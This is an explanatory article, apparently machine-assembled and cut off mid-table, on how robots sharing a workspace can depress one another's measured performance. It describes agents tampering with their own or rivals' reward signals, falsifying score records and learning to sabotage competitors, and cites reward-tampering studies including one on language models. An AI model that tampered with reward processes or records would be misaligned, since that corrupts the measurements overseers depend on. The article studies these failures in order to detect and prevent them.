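# When one robot interferes with another's measured performance in a shared space

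## What it means for one robot to interfere with another's measured performance

Robots that work in the same space can lower one another's measured performance. One robot may block another's path, take the object it was heading for, disturb its sensors or corrupt the record of what it did. This matters when an operator judges robots individually, because a robot's low score may reflect another robot's behaviour rather than its own ability.

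In an invented example, two picking robots share a warehouse aisle, carrying items from shelves to a conveyor. Each makes 60 picks an hour when alone in the aisle, but 54 when both work normally, because they sometimes have to wait for each other to pass. If robot 1 spends part of each hour parked across the aisle, its rate falls by 5 to 49, while robot 2's falls by 15 to 39. Their combined rate drops from 108 picks an hour to 88. Robot 1 makes fewer picks than before, but an operator comparing the two robots now sees it 10 picks ahead instead of tied.

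### Metrics, rewards and policies

A robot's metric is the number by which an operator judges it, here picks per hour. Many robots follow fixed programs, and the metric is the only number used to score them. Others learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Leike, Krueger and colleagues describe the general set-up in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). At every time step, an agent takes an action, such as a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next actions, given everything it has seen and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase total or average reward.

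A robot's reward can differ from the metric used to judge its performance. The designer of robot 1 might reward it for each scanned item and subtract a little for distance travelled, while the operator's dashboard shows only picks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes a simulation platform from the AI company DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It separates the true measure of how well a policy does the task, set by whoever poses the task, from the feedback that the agent's designer chooses for training. People often confuse the two because in a simulator the same signal is usually used for both.

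The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this model has room for only one adaptive agent: any other agent is part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. That is a poor description of an aisle in which both robots learn. He brought over from game theory the Markov game, in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward. In the notation of *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), slightly simplified, a Markov game for n robots has these parts:

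- a set of states s, for instance the positions of both robots and of all the items;
- for each robot i, a set of actions aᵢ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that the next state is s′ given the present state and everybody's actions;
- for each robot i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Robot i sees only its own observation oᵢ and chooses its action aᵢ using a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). Training aims to raise the expected value of the sum rᵢ(0) + γrᵢ(1) + γ²rᵢ(2) + …. Here rᵢ(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight.

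Robot 2's reward r₂ and the transition function both depend on robot 1's action a₁, so robot 1 can affect robot 2's reward directly or by changing the state in which robot 2 acts next. Parking across the aisle does the latter. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* describes the agents' decision problems as linked only through the reward and transition functions. It also separates zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, from general-sum games, in which rewards can add up to anything. If picks are the reward, the aisle is a general-sum game because parking reduces both robots' picks by different amounts.

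Robot 2 may also be unable to tell why its reward fell. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study the beneficial case, in which an agent gains from something another did out of its sight, as when a neighbour leaves a parking spot open. A learner in that position struggles to work out which actions led to the reward, and there is no obvious reason why unseen harm should be easier to trace.

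### Reward tampering by a single agent

So far we have treated the reward as a mathematical function that nobody can alter. In a real warehouse, scanners, cameras, cables and code produce it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call all of this the reward process. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Reward tampering is influence on the reward process that weakens or breaks the link between the intended and observed rewards. They analyse one agent and its own reward, and classify tampering by which part of the process the agent influences.

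In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that converts information about the world into a number. Everitt and colleagues write the observed reward at time t as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function in use at that time; the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). In their example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but the designer wants only diamonds. One tile holds the value of a rock and another the value of a diamond, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward will set both values to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

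The agent can also falsify the information that goes into the reward rule without changing the rule itself. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering (RF is short for reward function). In their second grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The highest-reward behaviour is to fill the view with fakes and then go and look at the goal area. Another example is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving.

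Both of these differ from exploiting a badly written reward function. Leike and colleagues use the term reward gaming when the reward function works as built but rewards undesirable behavior, and reward tampering when something interferes with the process that computes the reward. Fixing gaming requires a better reward function, while preventing tampering may require stronger protection of hardware and software. The two categories can overlap. Everitt and colleagues describe RF-input tampering as a type of gaming, because the reward function runs correctly but on misleading inputs.

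The problem rarely arises in ordinary reinforcement learning research, which assumes that the reward an agent observes matches the true reward, whatever the agent does. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption. Their platform drops it by storing the reward in the simulated room, as the distance between two blocks that the agent can bump into or pick up. In one task, the agent was supposed to gather apples. An agent trained on the reward it read from the blocks ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them off, because moving them changed the reading by far more than any apple could. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations gathered apples and left the blocks alone, so whether an agent interferes with its reward depends on the kind of feedback it is trained on as well as on whether it has the opportunity.

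These were simulations built to make tampering easy. Kumar and colleagues point out that engineers often keep real robots physically apart from the machines that calculate their rewards. Later work applied the term beyond these simulations. For example, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) looks for reward tampering in language models.

### Obstruction, score tampering and learning-signal manipulation

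A second robot in the aisle has its own reward process and its own record of results. Isolation that protects a robot's reward from that robot may do nothing to protect it from the other robot. In REALab, the feedback an agent observes depends on the state of the room, and in a Markov game every robot's actions help determine that state. The case of an agent that carries off its own blocks extends easily to one that carries off another agent's.

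Three kinds of interference are then possible. One is obstruction, in which a robot physically lowers another robot's actual performance. For example, when robot 1 parks across the aisle, robot 2 really delivers only 39 items.

Score tampering is making another robot's recorded result differ from what it achieved. For example, robot 1 might roll in front of the scanner while robot 2 puts its items on the conveyor. All 54 items reach the packing station, but the system records only 39 of them for robot 2.

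Learning-signal manipulation means changing the rewards or feedback another robot learns from. Suppose robot 2 is still learning on the job and loses reward whenever its proximity sensor registers a near-collision. If robot 1 shines its rangefinder into that sensor each time robot 2 enters the aisle, the sensor registers near-collisions that never happened. Robot 2 then learns to avoid the aisle, and it may keep avoiding it after robot 1 has gone.

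| Invented case | Robot 2 really picks | The record shows | Robot 2 alone in the aisle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots work normally | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Obstruction | 39 | 39 | 60 |
| Score tampering | 54 | 39 | 60 |
| Learning-signal manipulation | fewer as training goes on | the same as it picks | below 60 until it relearns |

The table assumes that robot 2 learns nothing lasting except in the bottom row. In practice, the cases can overlap. If the scanner's count is also robot 2's reward, blocking the scanner corrupts both the record of robot 2's performance and what robot 2 learns.

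Only score tampering and learning-signal manipulation are tampering in the strict sense, because both interfere with the process that turns events into numbers. Even this stretches the definition a little, since a metric need not be anyone's reward. A parked robot leaves that process intact, so the scanner still works and 39 is an accurate count for a bad hour.

Obstruction is still part of this subject because operators use the metric to decide which robot to keep, buy or retrain. Robot 2's metric fell from 54 to 39 for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the two robots are equally good when each works alone.

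Littman showed that a fixed policy's score can change greatly with its opponent. He tested his learning algorithms on a two-player soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. A player that tries to enter the other's square fails to move and loses the ball, so a good defence is "to stand where the other player wants to go". One policy, trained by a standard method against an opponent that moved at random, won 99.4% of its games against such an opponent. It won 26.1% against an opponent that followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won 0% of its games against that challenger. It did badly partly because it was predictable and therefore easy to block. Blocking is also an aim in soccer, as it is not in a warehouse. Still, none of the three percentages alone gives a fair idea of the policy.

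The two-robot case also differs from the single-agent case in motive. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. An agent that tampers with its own reward meets this condition almost by definition. But robot 1 gains nothing from a false record of robot 2's picks unless robot 1's reward depends on that record. It does, for example, if robot 1 is rewarded by a relative score, which rises when another robot's result falls.

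An agent can also have an incentive to interfere because doing so changes how another agent behaves. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagine two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant that must learn what its human wants from human behaviour. The teams produce two types of vaccine and disagree about the right mix. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The human on the other team gives in and stops giving truthful feedback, so that team's assistant learns the wrong reward and acts in a way that suits the manipulator. This short thought experiment involves humans and no robots, but it shows that an agent can benefit from corrupting another's learning even when nobody ranks the two.

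### Congestion and aimed interference

Robots can harm one another's results without gaining anything. In the aisle, each robot drops from 60 picks to 54 when the other arrives, and neither benefits from the other's loss. Congestion means losses like these, which robots cause one another merely by sharing space. Interference is aimed when a robot has learned or chosen it because the other's loss raises its own score. This doesn't require malice or awareness. It is enough that training made the behaviour more frequent because the other robot's loss was rewarded.

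By that definition, the fall from 54 to 39 could be congestion or aimed interference. Robot 1 may have parked across the aisle because a wheel jammed, or because that spot is the closest to its next shelf. In the latter case, it would benefit just as much from the spot if robot 2 were switched off, so the loss counts as congestion. If robot 1 parks there because its score rises with every pick that robot 2 misses, the interference is aimed. The 5 picks that robot 1 gives up only hint at aimed interference, since a jammed wheel would also reduce its picks. A remedy for one may not fix the other. Wider aisles or better traffic planning reduce congestion, but they don't change whatever rewards robot 1 for robot 2's missed picks.

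Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction. He uses the term coordination failure for agents that clash although their goals are compatible, and adversarial optimization for an opponent that exploits the gaps in a victim's model of the situation. One of his models of coordination failure fits the aisle quite well. Agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. They can't use the money they spend on capturing the resource to make use of it, so all of them would do better if all of them bid less. Robots in a crowded aisle lose time in the same way when they jostle for position, even though none of them is trying to harm the others.

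Even with only one agent, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it is actively tampering with its feedback or merely failing to keep the feedback mechanism working. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish the two. An agent exploring at random will also knock blocks over. They can measure how much corruption occurred and how well the agent did at its real task, and compare both with a baseline agent. Tests for a shared aisle need the same kind of comparison.

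### Names and neighbouring research

Very little work uses the term "multi-agent reward tampering". Manheim comes closest to a general catalogue, which includes an opponent that modifies the victim's reward function, an opponent that alters externally stored scoring rules, and false evidence fed into the data a victim learns from. He argued that safety researchers had paid these failures little attention, and four years later Ward and colleagues still called their own version of the problem neglected. Manheim's models are deliberately simple, though, and his examples come mostly from finance, poker and online pricing. His categories also concern metrics and models that go wrong, so a robot stuck behind another robot fits them only loosely.

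*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "multi-agent specification gaming" for a different problem, in which software agents that vote on decisions learn from one another how to exploit the voting or the confidence scores. Those agents fail together by exploiting a shared measure, whereas robot 1 gains at robot 2's expense.

Multi-agent tests are also scarce, even for software. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found hardly any in the system cards that AI developers publish with their models, and warned that tests on a single agent cannot show how a larger group would evolve. For robots in a shared space, most of the usable evidence comes from research with other aims, such as training robots to compete, keeping traffic moving or dividing credit within a team.

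## Checking whether a scoring scheme pays a robot to harm another

An operator can often tell from the scoring formula whether a scheme rewards interference, before any robot has learned to interfere. The check goes like this:

1. Write the robot's score as a formula, including every term that depends on another robot.
2. Pick one act of interference. Estimate its cost c, which is how much it lowers the robot's own result, and its harm h, which is how much it lowers the rival's.
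3. Put both changes into the formula. If the score goes up, the scheme rewards the act.

In the warehouse aisle, parking lowers robot 1's rate from 54 picks an hour to 49 and robot 2's from 54 to 39, so c = 5 and h = 15.

For a learning robot, the reward is the formula to check, because training raises the reward and may not use the metric at all. The metric also needs checking if the operator uses it to decide which policies to keep and copy to other robots. This selection favours any behaviour that raises the metric, even when no robot's reward depends on another robot.

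### The break-even ratio

If robot 1's score is its own picks, parking lowers it by 5. If the score is instead its own picks minus λ times robot 2's picks, where λ is a weight the designer chooses, parking changes it by −c + λh. This change is positive when λ is greater than c/h, which in the aisle is 5/15, or one third.

| Robot 1's score | Both work normally | Robot 1 parks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
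| Own picks | 54 | 49 | −5 |
| Own picks minus 0.2 × rival's | 43.2 | 41.2 | −2 |
| Own picks minus 0.5 × rival's | 27 | 29.5 | +2.5 |
| Own picks minus rival's | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Own share of combined picks | 50% | 55.7% | +5.7 points |
| Combined picks | 108 | 88 | −20 |

Robot 1's share of combined picks rises whenever parking reduces its own picks by a smaller fraction than robot 2's. This is easy to overlook because the formula for the share doesn't subtract anything. If robot 1 is scored on the combined total instead, parking lowers its score by c + h. A difference reward, which is the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without robot 1, also falls by 20.

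The result is worse when both robots have the score in the fourth row. Each robot gains 10 by parking, whatever the other does. If both park and the losses add up, each makes 34 picks. Their scores return to zero, but the aisle now delivers 68 items an hour instead of 108.

In a larger fleet, the operator might compare each robot with the average of its N − 1 rivals. With λ = 1, blocking one rival changes the blocker's score by −5 + 15/(N − 1). The blocker gains 10 when N = 2, breaks even when N = 4 and loses 2 when N = 6. But the protection from a larger fleet depends on the act harming only one rival. If a parked robot blocks an aisle and every rival loses 15 picks, the average falls by 15 whatever the fleet's size.

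Designers sometimes add such terms on purpose. To make learning agents compete, *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019) replaced each agent's reward with (1 − α) times its own reward minus α times the average reward of the others. Dividing by 1 − α gives the same kind of score, with λ = α/(1 − α). The competitors' average reward counts for more than the agent's own once α passes 0.5. In a two-robot aisle, parking would raise a robot's score at any α above 0.25.

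The ratio c/h varies by act, so a scheme's safety depends on the act with the lowest ratio. Suppose robot 1 could hide 15 of robot 2's items from the scanner by giving up one pick. The score uses robot 2's recorded result, so h is 15 and the break-even weight drops from 1/3 to 1/15. Lasting harm also lowers the ratio. If robot 2 learns to avoid the aisle for the rest of the day after an hour of having its proximity sensor triggered, h includes all the picks it misses that day.

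Speed also matters, because a slow robot gives up fewer picks while parked. If robot 1 worked at half its normal speed, it would lose about 2.5 picks in the same time parked, while robot 2 would still lose 15. Blocking would then raise robot 1's score whenever λ is above 1/6. This threshold is lowest when a slow robot blocks a fast one.

### When there are too few jobs

So far, the items robot 2 missed stayed on the shelves, so robot 1 gained nothing from them under an absolute score. If jobs are scarce, some of those items may pass to robot 1. Let ρ be the share of robot 2's lost jobs that robot 1 picks up. Parking then changes robot 1's own picks by −c + ρh, so it raises robot 1's absolute score when ρ is above c/h, which is again one third.

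For example, if robot 1 collects 60% of the 15 jobs that robot 2 loses, it gains 9 picks and gives up 5. Its rate rises from 54 to 58, robot 2's falls to 39, and the combined total drops from 108 to 97. Robot 1's score went up because it got in the way, even though the operator never asked for a comparison between the robots.

The effects of scarcity and relative scoring also add together. With two robots, parking raises the blocker's score when λ + ρ is greater than c/h. A relative-scoring weight of 0.2 is safe when jobs are plentiful, and an absolute score is safe when only a fifth of the lost jobs pass to the blocker. When the weight is 0.2 and a fifth of the lost jobs pass to the blocker, the sum is 0.4 and robot 1 gains a point by parking.

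Learning agents have shown this effect in simulation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) used a game called Gathering, in which agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Hitting a rival earned no reward, so an agent could gain from it only by getting more apples. Agents learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce and less aggressive ones when apples were plentiful. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version in which an apple is worth 1 and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. It describes a tradeoff like the one in the aisle, where attacking wastes the attacker's time and lowers the total but can leave the attacker with more apples. These are software agents on a grid, and they support the direction of the effect but not any particular threshold.

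Scarcity can reward deception as well as blocking. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) predicted that a self-interested agent would learn to send false information when all agents draw rewards from a finite pool.

### Rankings as contests

Under a ranking, a robot that is one pick ahead may score the same as one that is 20 ahead, and luck can decide a close result. Economists study this situation as a contest, in which people spend effort or money to win a prize and losers don't get back what they spent. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews the economic research on contestants who harm one another.

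Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) defines sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output ...". In the terms used above, both c and h are positive. Motive isn't part of the definition, so it would include a robot that wastes time in the aisle and delays others for no benefit. Chowdhury and Gürtler use a narrower meaning, closer to aimed interference, in which the contestant acts deliberately and expects to gain from the damage.

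Their basic model has one winner's prize and equal prizes for all the losers. The payoff of contestant i is

payoffᵢ = w₂ + pᵢ(e, s)Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

where:

- w₂ is the value of a loser's prize;
- Δw is the prize spread, the winner's prize w₁ minus w₂;
- e is the list of all contestants' productive efforts, and eᵢ is contestant i's own effort;
- s is the list of everybody's acts of sabotage, sᵢ is the part of it that contestant i chooses, and sᵢⱼ is the amount i directs at contestant j;
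- pᵢ(e, s) is the probability that i wins, given all those choices;
- cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ) is what i's effort and sabotage cost it, in the same units as the prizes. Unlike the single number c above, this is a function.

The winning probabilities add up to 1, so reducing a rival's chance leaves more for the others. A contestant gains from a little more sabotage as long as the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the prize spread, exceeds the extra cost. At the best level for i, the two are equal:

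(∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ)Δw = ∂cᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ

The symbol ∂ marks the change in one quantity when another changes slightly and everything else stays the same.

The aisle example allows a rougher version of the same calculation. Suppose the robot that leads each hour gets a bonus of Δw points, and robot 1 normally leads half the time. Parking puts it 10 picks ahead on average, which we assume raises its chance of leading to 80%. If it also earns a point per pick, parking raises its expected score when 0.3 × Δw is greater than the 5 points it loses by parking, so the bonus must be about 17 points or more.

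A wider prize spread raises sabotage because it makes any extra chance of winning more valuable. Lazear's remedy was to narrow the spread, but this also weakens the incentive to work. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a natural test from Spanish football, where the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls.

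Lighter penalties have the same effect. After a 2009 rule change in judo let fighters commit one minor offence without a penalty, they committed more of them. Sabotage is also more tempting in a close contest, where a small loss can change who wins. In British horse racing, jockeys impeded other horses more often in races where stronger horses carry more weight to make the race closer. An operator who adjusts scores so that old and new robots compete on equal terms may have the same problem.

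Having few rivals also raises the risk of sabotage. Extra effort improves a contestant's chances against everyone, while sabotaging one rival improves them only against that rival and helps all the other contestants too. The same reasoning applies to the fleet average, where blocking one of five rivals lost points. Chowdhury and Gürtler found little evidence that tests this reasoning. In one experiment, the number of contestants had no effect, but each act of sabotage harmed every opponent, as when a robot blocks the whole aisle.

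### Why the best contestant is the usual target

When there are at least three contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. Lowering a rival's output helps only if the saboteur then beats everyone else too. Sabotaging a weak contestant is usually pointless because a stronger one is still ahead. If one rival is certain to beat all the other rivals, sabotaging anyone else has no effect on the saboteur's chances.

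Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, modeled contestants who know one another's abilities and can each divide their sabotage among their rivals. Suppose robot A is more likely to win than robot B, and robot C is sabotaging both. If C's effort depends only on its total amount of sabotage, C can shift a little of it from B to A with no extra effort and improve its own chances. The contest can reach equilibrium only when A and B are equally likely to win.

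If each unit of sabotage removes a fixed amount of output and everyone sabotages everyone else, the same argument applies to every pair, so all n contestants win with probability 1/n, whatever their abilities. In one of Münster's examples, two contestants have low costs and a third has costs up to two and a half times as high, yet all three can have the same chance of winning if luck affects the results enough. When abilities differ more, nobody sabotages the weakest contestant, so the chances are no longer equal, though sabotage still narrows the gap between them.

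A ranking can therefore pick the wrong winner even with honest record-keeping. Suppose robot 2 is the better picker and makes 60 picks an hour in the shared aisle to robot 1's 54. If robot 1 parks, it loses 5 picks an hour (c) and robot 2 loses 15 (h), so robot 1 wins 49 to 45. Parking can reverse any true lead smaller than h − c, which here is 10 picks an hour.

Münster also found that some contestants are "easy victims", who lose more output from the same amount of sabotage. Under his assumptions, the contestants who are hardest to sabotage have the best chances, and productive ability makes no difference. An operator's ranking could therefore favour the robot with the best-shielded sensors. The best contestants may even do better by staying out of the contest. An owner could withdraw a robot if they expect it to spend the trial stuck behind other people's robots.

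Sometimes the best target for sabotage is the weakest rival rather than the strongest. Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss contests where everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize. Sabotaging the weakest makes sense there because each contestant wants someone else to stay in last place. An operator who retires the lowest-ranked robot each month creates this kind of contest, and a slow robot may look worse than it is because others are sabotaging it. In a contest between teams, the weakest member of the other team can also be the best target if its work is hard to replace.

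In practice, people target strong rivals. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) examines ten years of design contests on Threadless, a website where members submit designs and rate one another's work. The data include more than 38 million ratings from 75,000 people. Skilled members gave unfairly low ratings to their closest competitors and were lenient towards people who didn't threaten their chances. Less skilled members mostly promoted their own work instead. In the paper's simple model, one reason to target good designs is that a rating of zero takes more away from a design that deserves a high rating. This is a human case of score tampering, since the ratings changed while the designs stayed the same.

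### A laboratory test of prizes and sabotage

Sabotage is hard to study in workplaces because contestants usually hide it. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran a laboratory contest in which they could record every act. Their 336 students played for real money in groups of four, each with one manager and three workers, and stayed in the same group for all 30 rounds.

In each round, the manager offered a total wage of 300 or 600 and chose how unequally to divide it. The spread between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes could be 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. The manager could also offer no contract. Each worker then chose an effort e from 0 to 100, at a cost of e²/70, and a sabotage level s from 0 to 50, at a cost of s²/20. A worker's output was their effort plus a random number between −60 and 60, minus the sabotage levels chosen by the other two workers. The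 worker with the highest output won.

The contest model gives exact predictions for this game. When all three workers behave alike, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120, because the random number has a range of 120. A worker should raise effort until the cost of one more unit, 2e/70, equals the expected gain from it, Δw/120. This gives e = 7Δw/24, and the same step for sabotage gives s = Δw/12. With the widest spread, workers should choose an effort of 56 and sabotage of 16.

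Effort and sabotage both rose with the spread, but less steeply than predicted. For each unit of spread, effort rose by 0.110 instead of 0.292, and sabotage by 0.041 instead of 0.083. Compared with equal pay, the widest spread raised effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Because two others sabotaged each worker, the added sabotage cancelled about 16 of those 21 extra units, and the manager got very little more output.

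Harbring and Irlenbusch then changed the wording of the instructions. The basic version used neutral language, and workers chose "numbers A and B". When the instructions described an employer and employees and used the word "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of that drop came from rounds with equal pay, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3. In rounds with unequal prizes it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could easily be chance.

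Letting all four players send text messages worked better. Average sabotage fell to 4.4 and average effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6. Much of this came from managers changing the contest. They offered equal pay in 60% of rounds, up from 29%, and groups often agreed on a high fixed wage in return for hard work. The effects of communication on effort and sabotage disappeared in the final round, when players had no future cooperation to protect.

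In another version, workers could not sabotage one another, and managers chose unequal prizes in about 85% of rounds, compared with 59% in the basic version. The revised *Sabotage in Tournaments*, published in 2011, kept the main conclusions. However, the experiment had few independent groups, with 24 in the basic version and 12 in each of the versions with the new wording or text messages.

### Which findings apply to robots

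Some of these results assume only that an agent acts to raise its score: the c/h threshold, the effects of prize spread and cost, and the incentive to target the strongest rival. They predict which behaviour a scheme rewards. Whether a robot learns that behaviour depends on its training, and a robot that can't tell its rivals apart can't learn to target the strongest. The students also responded less than half as strongly as the model predicted, so its numbers are a poor guide to how much sabotage to expect.

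Other results depend on people's feelings and norms. Under equal pay, sabotage cost workers money and gained them nothing, yet it still averaged 5.7 in the basic version. In another experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, people on fixed wages paid to damage others' results when they could see how they ranked. A robot has no reason to do this unless its reward, or the operator's choice of which policies to keep, depends on rank.

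The effect of the word "sabotage" is also specific to people. Renaming a variable won't improve the behavior of a robot that learns only from numbers. Higher total wages made students work harder without changing how much they sabotaged one another, which Harbring and Irlenbusch attribute to people returning a kindness. Adding a constant to a robot's reward in every round, whatever it does, gives it no such motive. Human contestants may also feel guilty about harming others, and the contest model can count this guilt as part of the cost of sabotage. For a robot, that part is zero unless a designer adds it, for example as a penalty.

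Communication is harder to classify. Its effect lasted only while the players had future rounds together, which suggests self-interest explains at least some of it. Learning robots that meet repeatedly might reach similar arrangements, but we can't conclude that from the experiment.

Robots controlled by language models may fall somewhere in between, because these models learn from human writing. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that when the prompts covered several rounds and the game wasn't zero-sum, language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of settling on a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. According to the paper, the results depend on the prompt and the model.

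Competition can still bring out hostile behaviour in language models. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models debating each other behaved competitively less often when there was a fair judge. Increasing the group from 4 to 10 made no significant difference. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models for envy by asking them to divide points between themselves and another model, first without any comparison and then after telling them who was ahead. The models made envious choices in some situations but not others. Neither study involved robots, but an operator can't assume that a language model will ignore a score that rewards interference.

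### Zero-sum scores and zero-sum tasks

A scoring scheme can be zero-sum even if the work is not. If each robot's score is its own picks minus the other's, the two scores add up to zero whether the aisle delivers 108 items an hour, 88 with one robot parked, or 68 with both parked. Ranking the robots is also zero-sum, because one can move up only if another moves down. The conflict comes from the scoring, since both robots could do well if they had enough items and space.

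Operators have good reasons to compare robots. Both may pick less on a quiet night, and comparing them removes that effect from their scores. It is also often easier to see which robot did better than to measure exactly how well each did. But scoring robots by comparison also means that each one scores higher when the other does worse.

An experiment with the video game Pong shows how much of the conflict can come from the scoring. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained two players under different rewards for scoring a point, while the paddles, ball and court stayed the same. As the reward fell and then became a penalty, the players moved from competing to keeping the ball in play. Halving the reward did not change how many times they hit the ball per point. When scoring earned nothing or brought a penalty, they learned to avoid restarting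 the game after a point.

Scoring whole teams against each other creates conflict between teams and may not remove it within them. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) studies contests in which the prize is good for some members of a group and bad for others. Members who would be worse off if their group won may sabotage it. A robot could have this incentive if winning moved its fleet to a building where that robot earned less reward.

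Some tasks are close to zero-sum. If the warehouse receives a fixed number of orders and either robot could handle them all, nearly every job that robot 2 loses goes to robot 1, and ρ is close to 1. Removing a relative score won't remove this conflict, because the robots are competing for the same jobs. If ρ is close to zero, the jobs that robot 2 loses go undone. Any gain that robot 1 makes from parking then comes from the scoring formula, and the operator can change the formula without adding orders or widening the aisle.

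## How competing robots have learned to obstruct one another physically

Robots trained against rivals have learned to block them, take their building materials and force them into obstacles. Most of this happened in simulated games, and some of it on real machines. In most cases the robots discovered the tactic themselves because it raised their score.

### Physical routes and the traces they leave

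Someone inspecting a shared site can look for five physical routes. In the table, robot 1 obstructs robot 2, as in the warehouse aisle.

| Route | What robot 2 loses | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Occupying a passage | Picks per hour, through waiting and detours | Robot 1 stationary or slow where robot 2 needs to pass; waiting times in robot 2's log |
| Holding a charger or station | Working hours, and so picks per day | Robot 1 still docked after reaching full charge; robot 2 queuing with a low battery |
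| Taking or moving shared objects | Picks, through searching and failed attempts | Objects missing from their recorded places; lifts in robot 1's log that match no job |
| Undoing finished work | Jobs that survive a later inspection | A gap between the log of completed jobs and what is on the site |
| Pushing | Speed, and working time after falls or damage | Contact readings, sudden sideways jumps in position, repairs |

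Some metrics miss these losses. If robot 1 sits on the only charger, robot 2 may work fewer hours and make fewer picks per day, but still make its normal 54 picks per working hour. If robot 1 removes an item that robot 2 has already delivered, robot 2's score won't change if a scanner counted the item on arrival. Robot 1 may even get credit for delivering the same item again.

The traces show where each robot was but rarely why it was there. The row on chargers is an inference, because none of the experiments below includes a charger. A charger resembles a narrow passage in that only one robot can use it at a time.

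### Craft robots with one block too few

The experiment closest to a shared workplace comes from Tencent's Robotics X laboratory. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built an arena where wheeled robots construct things from hollow cubes and folding ramps. A robot can drive under a block, lift it and set it down elsewhere, or unfold a ramp to reach a higher floor.

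Two teams each try to build a two-floor structure, but the arena holds one block too few for both to finish. The first team to finish receives a completion reward and the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. The published description lists no reward for blocking or stealing.

The robots learned through self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against other learned policies instead of a hand-written opponent. Once one team's success rate passed a threshold, Zhao and colleagues froze its policy and trained only the other team until it passed the threshold too. Then the teams swapped roles. Each robot chose among eleven actions, such as moving, turning, lifting and dropping. Hand-written rules excluded actions that a real robot couldn't carry out or that didn't help with the task, so that training could focus on strategy.

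Two forms of obstruction appeared. In one, a green robot drove into the blue team's area and raised a block there, which kept the blue team from finishing. In the other, a green robot took a block out of the blue team's structure, carried it home and completed its own building. This theft combines two routes, taking an object and undoing finished work, and it easily passes the c/h test because the green team gains the block that the blue team loses.

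The blocking appeared in the training simulator, in a more realistic simulator and on the real robots. Zhao and colleagues report it only through descriptions and pictures. They don't count the matches in which a robot blocked or stole, or compare results with and without these tactics, so it's unclear how often robots blocked or whether blocking won many matches.

Moving the policies out of the training simulator, pyBullet, was difficult because all robots in it finish an action at the same moment. A real robot might need a second to move one block's length from a standstill, less if it is already rolling and more if it has to turn. Real robots therefore finish their actions at different times and reach situations that never occurred in training. The second simulator, Gazebo, reproduces this uneven timing.

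Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. One randomly replaced 30% of actions with a stop during training, to imitate actions that fail. The other recorded situations from runs in Gazebo and used them as starting points for more training in pyBullet. They tested both remedies on the competition and on a cooperative task in which the robots build the letters "TPX".

| Training | Competition, pyBullet | Competition, Gazebo | Cooperative task, Gazebo |
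|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.75% | 43.33% | 46.67% |
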